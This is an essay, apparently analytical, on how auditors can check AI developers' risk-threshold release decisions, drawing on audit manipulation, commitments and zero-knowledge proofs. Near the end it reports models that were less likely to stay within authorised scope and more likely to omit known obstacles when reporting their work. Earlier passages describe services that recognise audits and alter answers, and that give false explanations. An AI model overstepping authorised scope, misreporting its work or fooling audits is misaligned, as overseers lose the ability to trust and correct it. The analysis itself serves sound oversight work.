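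Ghanem and Zhang argue that real reductions in pollution wouldn't explain a jump. A city can close factories or ban cars for a day, which may produce more days with moderately low pollution, but it can't control the air precisely enough to land just under the limit. This argument is weaker for AI developers, who can add a safeguard, test again, and stop as soon as the estimate falls below 1%. A jump in their estimates could therefore come from real improvements, but it could also come from repeating the same test until a lucky result appears, or from false reporting. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026), which extends McCrary's test to rules with several thresholds at once, notes that in general the cause of a jump can't be identified from the jump alone.

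Publication habits can produce the same pattern. If developers publish estimates only for the models they release, and all of them follow a 1% threshold, no published estimate will be 1% or higher, even if every estimate is honest. So a bunching test is useful only if the auditor also sees the estimates for withheld models. Ghanem and Zhang say independent measurements would have been the best check, but they relied on the shape of the data because most cities and years had no such measurements.

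### A threshold recovered from logs

Spikes in a set of scores can also reveal how software works. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* used its filter's records, described earlier, to work out the score at which the filter began sending requests to a person for review. The released code contained 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49 as possible values for this threshold. The installation files set it to 0.42.

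The logs of 5,000 requests suggested a different threshold, 0.36. Before the filter made its decision, the software capped some scores at 0.05 below the threshold and raised others to 0.02 below it. The logs contained 158 scores of exactly 0.31 and 88 of exactly 0.34, which are 0.05 and 0.02 below 0.36. There were no matching spikes at those distances below the other three candidate thresholds.

An auditor who knew the threshold still couldn't check the decisions, because the software compared the threshold with a second score that it didn't record. This second score combined the logged score with other information. For 1,552 requests, the logged reason for the decision was a score below the review threshold, yet 1,030 of these requests had logged scores of 0.36 or more. An auditor who assumed that the logged score decided the outcome would have concluded that two thirds of these decisions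 broke the rule, but the records don't show whether any of them did.

The same confusion could arise with a developer's published estimates. Suppose a company publishes a 0.9% estimate from its test prompts, but its board considers a figure adjusted for safeguards. Even if the published estimate and threshold are both correct, an auditor may not be able to tell from them whether the company followed its rule.

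### The bouncer problem

A developer may offer a reason for a decision instead of the records. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their white shoes. A guest wearing white shoes can confirm that the stated reason applies, but cannot tell that it is not the real one.

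Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a remote service can always hide its use of a forbidden feature, such as age, from an auditor who sees only one explanation. After making its decision, the service constructs a second rule that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision in this one case, then falsely presents that rule as the explanation. Such rules are easy to find because, for any given person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted features give the decision the service has already made.

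Several explanations can reveal that a service is lying about its reasons, because it invents a new rule each time and the rules may conflict. If a club says it turned someone away for wearing white shoes but admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. They prove that any service that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, so an auditor who could test every possible input would find one.

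An auditor can need many tests to find two applications that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit applications to a German bank and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another applicant's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. To be 99% confident of finding such a pair, they estimated that an auditor would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. If the pairs are independent, the percentages imply somewhat fewer, about 107 and 1,700. A service could still block an auditor who sends that many near-identical applications.

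An auditor can apply this test to a chatbot by sending the same request from two accounts. Suppose a system refuses a customer's chemistry question because the customer works for a competitor, but cites a 1.3% risk estimate as the reason. If the system answers the same question from another account, the two decisions form an incoherent pair, unless the account is a permitted feature of the rule.

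A randomised rule makes this evidence much weaker, because two identical requests with separate draws can receive opposite decisions by chance. The auditor must then either see the seeds or send the request many times from each account and compare how often each decision occurs. Repeated testing is impossible for the release of a whole model, because nobody can submit the same model twice under different names and see what the developer decides.

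### When the developer knows it is being audited

Repeated queries are informative only if the auditor gets the same treatment as everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than users did.

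A provider can change the result of an audit by altering a few answers. Godinot and colleagues consider tests of whether a model gives favourable decisions equally often to two groups. If the auditor sends 200 queries for each group and the difference in their rates of favourable decisions is 0.01 above the permitted limit, the provider can pass by changing two answers.

A developer can use the same trick to get a model under a risk threshold. Suppose an auditor sends 2,000 prompts to a model that would answer 24 of them harmfully, a rate of 1.2%. If the developer recognises the audit and replaces five of the harmful answers with refusals, the measured rate falls to 0.95% and the model passes at a threshold of 1%.

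An auditor can try to catch this by including prompts whose ordinary answers it already knows, for instance because it has sent them from a private account. If the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has k such prompts, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one of these prompts. In the example, with 100 known prompts and q = 1, the auditor catches the five changes only 22% of the time. Most of the known prompts are wasted, because the developer has no reason to change harmless answers. If the auditor instead knows the ordinary answers to 10 of the 24 prompts that draw harmful ones, the probability is about 95%. But a changed answer isn't proof of cheating when the model's refusals also vary from run to run, so the auditor needs to send those prompts several times from each account.

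Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit within a larger set of queries. The provider must answer all of them, and a cryptographic method prevents it from learning which answers the auditor reads. To be confident of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

It also matters whether the platform knows what the auditor expects to see. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a platform that knows which sets of answers an auditor would find believable can always appear both honest and compliant. At least one believable set must pass the audit, because otherwise the audit would be pointless, and the platform can choose that set. An auditor who relies on a public benchmark with well-known answers has this problem. Private labelled examples help because the platform then has to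 guess how far it can depart from its real answers before the auditor notices.

Even an honest audit covers only the cases it tests. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates how much a company could change its model after an audit without contradicting its answers, and finds that every untested case adds room for manipulation. The auditor also faces a trade-off, because the cases that best restrict later changes are not the ones that give the most accurate picture of the current model. In experiments, the actual changes were much smaller than the worst case.

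Auditors can share the work of testing by pooling their queries, but the pool's reliability depends on its members. A developer that controlled one of them could feed in false results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) observes that researchers studying manipulated audits almost always trust the auditor, and that earlier work on pooled audits had not considered dishonest participants.

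### Choosing an estimator to get the decision

Full access to the evidence does not prevent a developer from manipulating the choice of estimator. Equally accurate estimators can disagree about individual cases, as the medical question-answering models did, so the developer can pick one that gives the answer it wants. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of doing this. The developer can train a model normally and then edit its internal numbers to change one prediction, or it can train many models by ordinary methods and disclose only one that makes the preferred prediction.

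Chou and colleagues prove that if a model has enough adjustable parameters, roughly one for each case, a developer can move one case's estimate to almost any value without affecting the estimates for the other tested cases. On four data sets about credit, income and rearrest, they could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the original.

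Selecting among models can change fewer decisions, but it is harder to detect. Among models with Brier scores within 1% of the best, Chou and colleagues found one that reversed the decision for 4.6% of people in the income data and one that reversed it for 48.5% of applicants in German credit, the smallest data set. When they also required the models to do well on other measures, including calibration and equal treatment of groups, the shares fell to 3.4% and 35.0%.

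The next table shows which method an auditor could detect at each level of access, assuming developers describe their methods vaguely but don't tell outright lies.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to send queries | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Passes |
| Also a plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

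If a developer selects a model for the result it gives, the model still passes even a full inspection, because nothing about it is false and the auditor can run the code on the data and get the same model. Only a plan registered in advance, listing the models the developer will try and how it will choose between them, shows that the choice came before the result.

The same can be done with overall estimates. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. Their reference model's estimate was 0.32, but models with nearly the same accuracy gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48. With the additional measures, the range was still 0.01 to 0.32. A developer estimating a model's overall risk makes similar choices about data and methods, and could try several combinations before publishing an estimate of 0.9%.

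An auditor is unlikely to detect a change to a single estimate from later outcomes. Calibration tests average over many cases, so changing one estimate among thousands barely affects them. For a single model, a release without harm is almost as likely when the true risk is 9% as when it is 0.9%.

Chou and colleagues recommend registered plans for one-off analyses. For constantly updated systems, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that anyone who disputes a decision can test the model that made it. They reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from bank lending to forensic DNA analysis. Many allow a regulator or court to demand code or data, but none of the fields requires developers to register a plan.

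## Making a decision checkable

A developer can spare auditors much of this guesswork by recording each decision as it is made and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that nobody can rewrite it later without being detected. With more effort, the developer can also prove that a particular model and rule produced the decision, without revealing either.

### What the record must contain

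To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs every input that could have changed it. Suppose the developer applies the smooth rule described earlier to the 0.9% case and gets a release probability of 0.6.

| Item | In the 0.9% case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at full precision, with its number format | 18/2,000, stored in 64 bits | Rounding moves an estimate across a threshold |
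| Model version | A hash of the weights and safeguards | The developer tests one model and releases another |
| Evaluation version | Prompts, grader, settings and number of runs | A repeat measures something else |
| Rule, threshold and margin | The smooth rule, with no margin | The developer fits the rule to the decision |
| Treatment of ties | Withhold if the seed is exactly 0.6 | Two auditors reach opposite answers |
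| Seed and its source | 0.31, from a public random value | Either decision looks legitimate |
| Override, with its author and reason | None | A director's choice passes for the rule's |

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* recommends that developers document the model that produces the estimates separately from the rule that turns them into decisions. An auditor can then run last year's estimates through this year's rule and see which decisions would have changed.

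The paper also shows why the record needs the actual code rather than just a summary. It reports two calibration errors, 0.0338 and 0.0413, for the same model on the same validation cases, because they were calculated by different procedures. Its model answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided". The written rule picks the most probable answer if any answer reaches its own threshold, and otherwise defers. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "no" 0.45. Because "no" reaches its threshold, the rule doesn't defer, but it picks "yes" even though 0.5 is far below the 0.9 threshold. An auditor with only a list of thresholds would expect "no".

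Some choices are made before the rule is applied. If a developer asks a predictor about the same risk in three wordings and uses the lowest answer, that choice may affect the decision more than the threshold does. Bengio and colleagues put such steps in separate code around their predictor and let this code use predicted consequences only through explicit, audited criteria. By that standard, the record should contain all three answers and the criterion for choosing among them. If the predictor averages over a random sample of intermediate statements, as theirs can, an auditor also needs the seed for that sample.

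### Procedural regularity

A developer could make a decision for reasons other than its stated rule and write a complete, consistent record afterwards. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that the rule was fixed before the decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the term procedural regularity for decisions made under a rule that was fixed in advance and applied consistently. It bases the idea on American due process law, which requires rules to apply generally instead of targeting individuals.

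Procedural regularity has four requirements. The same rule must decide every case, and the decision-maker must fix it before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule uses random numbers, no interested party may control them.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people, which exposed winners to reprisals as supposed collaborators. Publishing the software would not have resolved this suspicion, because the program took random numbers from the computer's operating system and so produced different winners on every run. Publishing the applications would have violated applicants' privacy.

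Insiders sometimes rig random draws. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for several American states, installed software on the system that controlled its draws and used information from that software to buy winning tickets. He was convicted in 2015.

### A protocol for a randomised rule

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer combines a document m with a secret random number k, called the opening key, and publishes

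c = H(m, k),

where H is a hash function. Nobody can work out m from c, and the developer can't find a different document that gives the same c. To open the commitment, the developer reveals m and k so that anyone can recompute c. The key is necessary because the contents may be easy to guess. A test with 2,000 prompts has only 2,001 possible results, so without a key an outsider could hash each one and see which matched.

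With commitments and a public source of random numbers, a developer can make a randomised decision that outsiders can check:

1. Before the evaluation, the developer commits to the model version, the evaluation plan and the rule, and registers the commitment under a case number. It also names a future public random value, such as the first one that a particular service publishes after noon on 1 March. The developer can then no longer fit the rule to the estimate or pick a convenient random value from the past.
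2. After the evaluation but before the random value appears, the developer commits to the estimate and the evidence behind it. This stops it from adjusting the estimate to suit the draw.
3. The developer waits for the random value. Since nobody can predict it, nobody can time the decision to get a favourable draw.
4. A program hashes the random value together with the commitments and the case number, and converts the result into a seed between 0 and 1. The developer can't redraw, because anyone can repeat the calculation, and it can't swap seeds between cases. If several models are meant to share one random threshold, the program leaves out everything specific to a case.
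5. The developer applies the rule. A seed of 0.31 is below the release probability of 0.6, so the rule says "release". If the developer withholds the model anyway, it has to record an override.
6. The developer opens the commitments, and auditors recompute the decision. If it has changed the rule or the estimate, the hashes no longer match.

Without the public random value, the seed would come from the commitments alone, and the developer could keep changing the opening key, which has no other effect on the decision, until it found a seed that led to release. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a similar attack on a system that checks the work of language models. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. At that speed, a developer whose estimate of 1.4% gave it a 10% chance of release would need about an eighth of a second, on average, to find such a seed.

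The developer can still redraw if it can register several commitments for one case and later open only one that led to release. Lim and Yong therefore require an independent service to accept exactly one record per case before the random value appears, and to tie any retry to the original case.

A developer who dislikes the result may also refuse to open its commitments. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the worst, as courts may when a party destroys evidence. For a release decision, that would mean barring the developer from releasing the model. But this penalty has no effect on a developer who wanted to withhold the model anyway.

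The random value can come from a public draw or from an online service such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes new values every few minutes. Some people distrust that service because the institute once standardised a random-number generator that probably contained a back door for the National Security Agency. Physical draws can also be biased, as in 1969, when the US military draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, favoured some months over others. Combining several independent sources is safer because the result is unpredictable if at least one source is, provided that nobody can choose a contribution after seeing the others.

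A chatbot's users can't wait minutes for a random value. Kroll and colleagues describe a faster method, in which the decision-maker, here the developer, commits to a secret random number well in advance and later combines it with a number from the person affected and an identifier for the case. The developer can't redraw the value because its secret number is fixed, and the user can't predict the result without knowing that number. Each user should have to keep the same number. Otherwise, someone whose request is refused could try again with a new one.

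### Proving a decision without revealing it

Developers often have good reasons not to open a commitment. Model weights are trade secrets, test prompts may contain instructions for attacks, and users can try to stay just below a published threshold. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses situations like these, in which proving a claim would expose a secret.

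A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome. A developer could use this scheme to prove that a secret estimate was below a secret threshold. This takes little computation because it involves only a comparison. Proving that a particular AI model produced the estimate takes far more, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation.

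*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover rewrites the model's calculation as equations in whole-number arithmetic and commits to the intermediate values. A matrix multiplication consists of large sums, which the prover can prove correct with a method called sumcheck. Sumcheck takes n short rounds for a sum of 2ⁿ terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a prover who started with a false total will almost certainly give a wrong answer in one of them. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

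Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a calculation over 64 tokens, about 1,600 times as long as the model took to generate its response on the same machine. Newer systems handle larger models. The next table gives figures that Xia and colleagues collected, including one from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. Hardware and settings differ between rows, so small differences in the figures mean little.

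| System | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | Server without graphics processors | 0.34 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Server without graphics processors | 0.69 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 graphics processor | 0.39 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | One A100 graphics processor | 0.26 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 0.019 seconds |

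Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, has by far the fastest system. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system handles up to 16,000 tokens and converts the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. But the company's technical post does not name the proof system, so outsiders can't check whether a false proof could pass.

These speeds make it feasible to prove a single evaluation of a medium-sized model. Suppose each of the 2,000 prompts in the 0.9% case takes up 2,048 tokens, including its answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model, zkLLM would need about 19 days on one processor, or under five hours on 100. At Attestable's speed, a 31-billion-parameter model would take less than a day on one processor. If another AI model graded the answers, the developer would have to prove the grading too. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs for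 the largest models as still requiring research and reports that none of the four vendors it studied offered them.

Proving only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 into 163 parts. Their system committed to the values passed between the parts, then proved the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds. If exactly one of the 161 middle parts was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. An even chance of finding the same fault would require 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance would require 160. Sampling therefore deters repeated cheating much better than it deters cheating once, on the release that matters most. Lim and Yong's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the weights.

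### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model produced an estimate doesn't show that the estimate is good. The uninformed forecaster could supply a valid proof for each of its 10,000 estimates of 0.9%. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that make it do the same calculation as a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the committed weights produced the output.

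The proof may also cover a different version of the model from the one in use. Most of these systems prove calculations in whole numbers, but developers usually run their models with decimals. In Lim and Yong's tests on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. A developer who wants to prove its risk estimates should therefore also make its decisions with the whole-number version.

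Faults in the proof software can undermine the guarantee. Xia and colleagues found that the version of zkLLM they tested didn't tie the weights to the claim being proved, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights.

A valid proof doesn't show that the developer disclosed its unfavourable runs. A developer could run ten evaluations privately, then register the plan for the best one and prove its result. This is harder if the developer commits to the model first and a later public random value selects the prompts from a large pool, because a good result on earlier prompts then doesn't guarantee a good result on the official ones. But the developer could still train the model on the whole pool, if it has access, or abandon the case and register a slightly altered model as a new case.

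The record can also omit real cases or include invented ones. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lottery operator could add fake entries and give any places they win to people of its choice. A chatbot developer could likewise leave the requests it handled improperly out of its log, and every remaining decision would still pass the audit. Users can expose such gaps if each receives a commitment with the answer and can check that the commitment appears in the published log.

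The mathematics works equally well for any threshold, so a developer whose limit is a 20% risk of catastrophe can prove that it followed its rule just as convincingly as one whose limit is 0.1%.

### Confidential access for a trusted auditor

An auditor with confidential access can investigate these gaps by reading the prompts to judge whether they resemble real attacks, asking staff about abandoned tests, looking for unreported runs on the company's servers, and questioning the choice of threshold. Such an audit is possible for a model of any size and needs no special cryptography. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, who may miss something, depend on the developer for future work, or leak secrets. By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof lets even a rival company or a hostile government check the result without learning the weights.

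In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose an option between the two. They run safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program it ran. This keeps the developer's model and the auditor's test set confidential, and users can later verify that the model they are using passed. An ordinary log doesn't allow that check because, as noze notes, it shows that someone called a model but not which weights produced the answer. However, users have to trust the hardware. NVIDIA's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and a developer who owns the machine is well placed to attempt one.

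Commitments take almost no effort and make confidential access more useful. An auditor who arrives a year after a release can check that the files they are shown are the ones the developer had at the time. Suppose the auditor finds ten evaluation runs on the company's servers, with estimates from 0.9% to 1.6%, and one published commitment, which opens to the run at 0.9%. The commitment alone would not have revealed the other nine runs, but without it the developer could claim that it had relied on all ten and judged the average risk acceptable.

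## Justifying a release to regulators and the public

A developer that can prove it followed its rule still has to explain why the rule permits the release. The people whom a model might harm usually had no say in the 1% threshold, and a cryptographic proof gives them no reason to accept it. In the 0.9% case, the developer's shortest explanation would be this argument:

1. The risk estimate of 0.9% comes from a calibrated source.
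2. The estimate is below the threshold of 1%.
3. A risk below 1% is acceptable.
4. Therefore, releasing the model is justified.

### Calibrated over which cases?

Suppose the developer's forecasters estimated a 1% risk in each of 400 past cases, and harm followed in 4 of them. The estimates match the overall harm rate, but not the rate for either type of case. Harm followed in 1 of the 380 cases involving software faults (about 0.3%) and 3 of the 20 involving deliberate misuse (15%). If the new model's main danger is misuse, the 20 misuse cases are the relevant ones, but they are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

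To check whether risk estimates are calibrated, a developer has to choose which class of cases to check them against. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class makes the evidence more relevant to the case at hand but leaves much less of it. The definition of calibration doesn't tell a developer which class to use, and a developer who chooses after seeing the results can often find a class that makes the estimates look good. For catastrophes caused by whole models, no class is nearly large enough. A developer who calls an estimate of that risk calibrated is expressing confidence in the method behind it, and has to defend the method.

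### A risk of what?

The comparison with 1% depends on which harms the estimate covers. Anterola and colleagues note that California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In California, the damage must come from a single incident. A developer who uses this definition could honestly estimate a 0.9% risk for a model that also makes fraud much easier. A thousand separate frauds of $10 million each would cost $10 billion, but none would count toward the estimate. This omission matters because most of the extra harm in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model comes from common attacks such as phishing, which rarely cost anyone a billion dollars at once.

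Even for the harm it does cover, sampling error means that the estimate can be below the threshold when the true risk is not.

### Acceptable to whom?

The cost formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If a safe release gains 1 unit and a harmful one loses 99, releasing at a risk of 0.9% gains 0.1 units on average. But if the developer and its customers receive all the benefits and other people suffer all the harm, the first group gains 0.991 units on average and the second loses 0.891. The positive total gives the second group no reason to agree to the release.

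In principle, the developer could pay 0.891 units into a compensation fund and still come out ahead. This would answer the objection for harms that money can repair, but the fund could not cover a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, or compensate the people who die in it.

Koessler and colleagues list other reasons people accept risks. They may have consented to them, or the operator may have used the best available technology or made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Who is exposed can also matter. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Nuclear regulators in the United States have also consulted the public about how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. That seems right, though a regulator answers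 only to its own public, and someone could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in another country.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument compares the release only with a threshold and not with the alternatives. Perhaps another month of work on safeguards would cut the risk from 0.9% to 0.1%, or perhaps the developer could start with vetted customers. Even a small risk is hard to justify if the developer could easily avoid it, so the developer also needs to explain why it rejected the safer options. It may have a good reason, such as defenders urgently needing the model to fix security flaws.

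### Why state a number at all?

A defender of numerical thresholds can grant all of this and reply that the same objections apply to unstated thresholds. A company that releases a model accepts some extra risk whether or not it states a limit. If it publishes its limit, critics can challenge it. They might ask why AI developers should allow themselves a 1% risk of disaster when American aviation rules limit failures that prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. This comparison is rough because the units differ. But if the company says only that it has reduced the risk "sufficiently", critics have to guess the limit before they can object to it.

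Koessler and colleagues argue that explicit thresholds also help a company allocate its safety budget consistently across risks and make it more likely to act on its own estimates. These are good reasons to publish a threshold but weaker reasons to base the release decision on it alone, because a precise limit can make a poor estimate look rigorous. A developer could publish the threshold and explain each departure from it.

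### How frontier developers decide now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capability, estimated risk or in other ways, and most have chosen capability. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies and conditions for halting deployment also in 9 of the 12.

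OpenAI has two overlapping policies. One is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. Under this framework, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

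OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer to using risk estimates. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But it publishes no maximum acceptable probability, and it defines its risk tiers by what a model can do. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

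OpenAI has adopted more mechanical rules for some internal decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one for security alerts, under which staff must halt the process that triggered an alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An auditor with the logs could check every such decision because this rule, unlike the company's release rule, has a deadline and a default.

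Anthropic has moved away from fixed conditions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rolled back that promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues note that this version also dropped cyberattacks as a category. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on the contents of risk reports, redactions, and how the company chooses outside reviewers and what access they get.

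Anthropic now gives outsiders more of its reasoning, but they have fewer fixed conditions to hold it to. In June, the company kept Mythos 5 from the public, partly because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Nobody could compare that decision with a cyber threshold, because Anthropic had never set one before version 3.0 removed the category.

For Google DeepMind, Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Its cyber threshold covers a model that helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company doesn't say how many dollars or lives count as severe.

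The table compares the three companies. The last row comes from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, and from OpenAI's framework.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | April 2025 and May 2026 |
| Basis of the cyber threshold | No threshold in version 3.0 | Added expected harm | What the model can do |
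| Probability stated in it | None | None | None |
| Who reviews or approves | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in high-risk cases | Internal safety and compliance councils | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

The same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, so an outsider who hears that one company's model crossed its threshold and another's didn't can't tell which model is more dangerous. The companies also take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI, for example, considers "marginal risk", the risk its model adds to what is already available. This is reasonable for one release, for the same reason that a harm check should compare answering with abstaining. But if every developer treats its rivals' models as given, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

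### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had done this before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence on 18 August that Astra might be the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

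OpenAI rated the model "Critical" but released it with stronger safeguards, as its policy allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users, along with outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. An outsider could check that OpenAI had defined the threshold before it assessed Astra, that it had publicly placed the model above it, and that others had tested the model. But an outsider couldn't check whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough to justify release, because OpenAI has never said how much risk would be too much.

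On 28 September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala added in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and the other on reporting its actions.

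Outsiders learned of the decision and the general reasons for it, but not the scores, the size of the decline or the threshold for release. Reports also differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model, Kanchwala wrote that it had scrapped the launch, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release it.

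Several researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold a model but wanted more information about it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that OpenAI had not explained publicly what it meant by scope and authorisation, and that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warns that training a model to do better on the failed tests may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agrees that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but adds that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

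If the company required a new model to do at least as well as the previous one, it did not set a limit on risk. Under that rule, a company whose previous model was very safe would have to withhold a model that is slightly worse but still safe, while a company whose previous model was dangerous could release one that is nearly as dangerous. The rule prevents a decline from one release to the next, but it does not require the first model in the series to have been acceptable.

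Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's detailed commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), lists some unfavourable results that OpenAI disclosed. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", and OpenAI released them.

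OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how it reported its actions, then released two others that had also become worse at a kind of reporting. There may be a good explanation. The later decline may have been smaller, the earlier model may have been withheld mainly because it failed to stay within scope, or the safeguards may have improved. OpenAI may also have changed its standard for release. An outsider could tell these explanations apart if they had that standard and the scores for all the models on the same tests.

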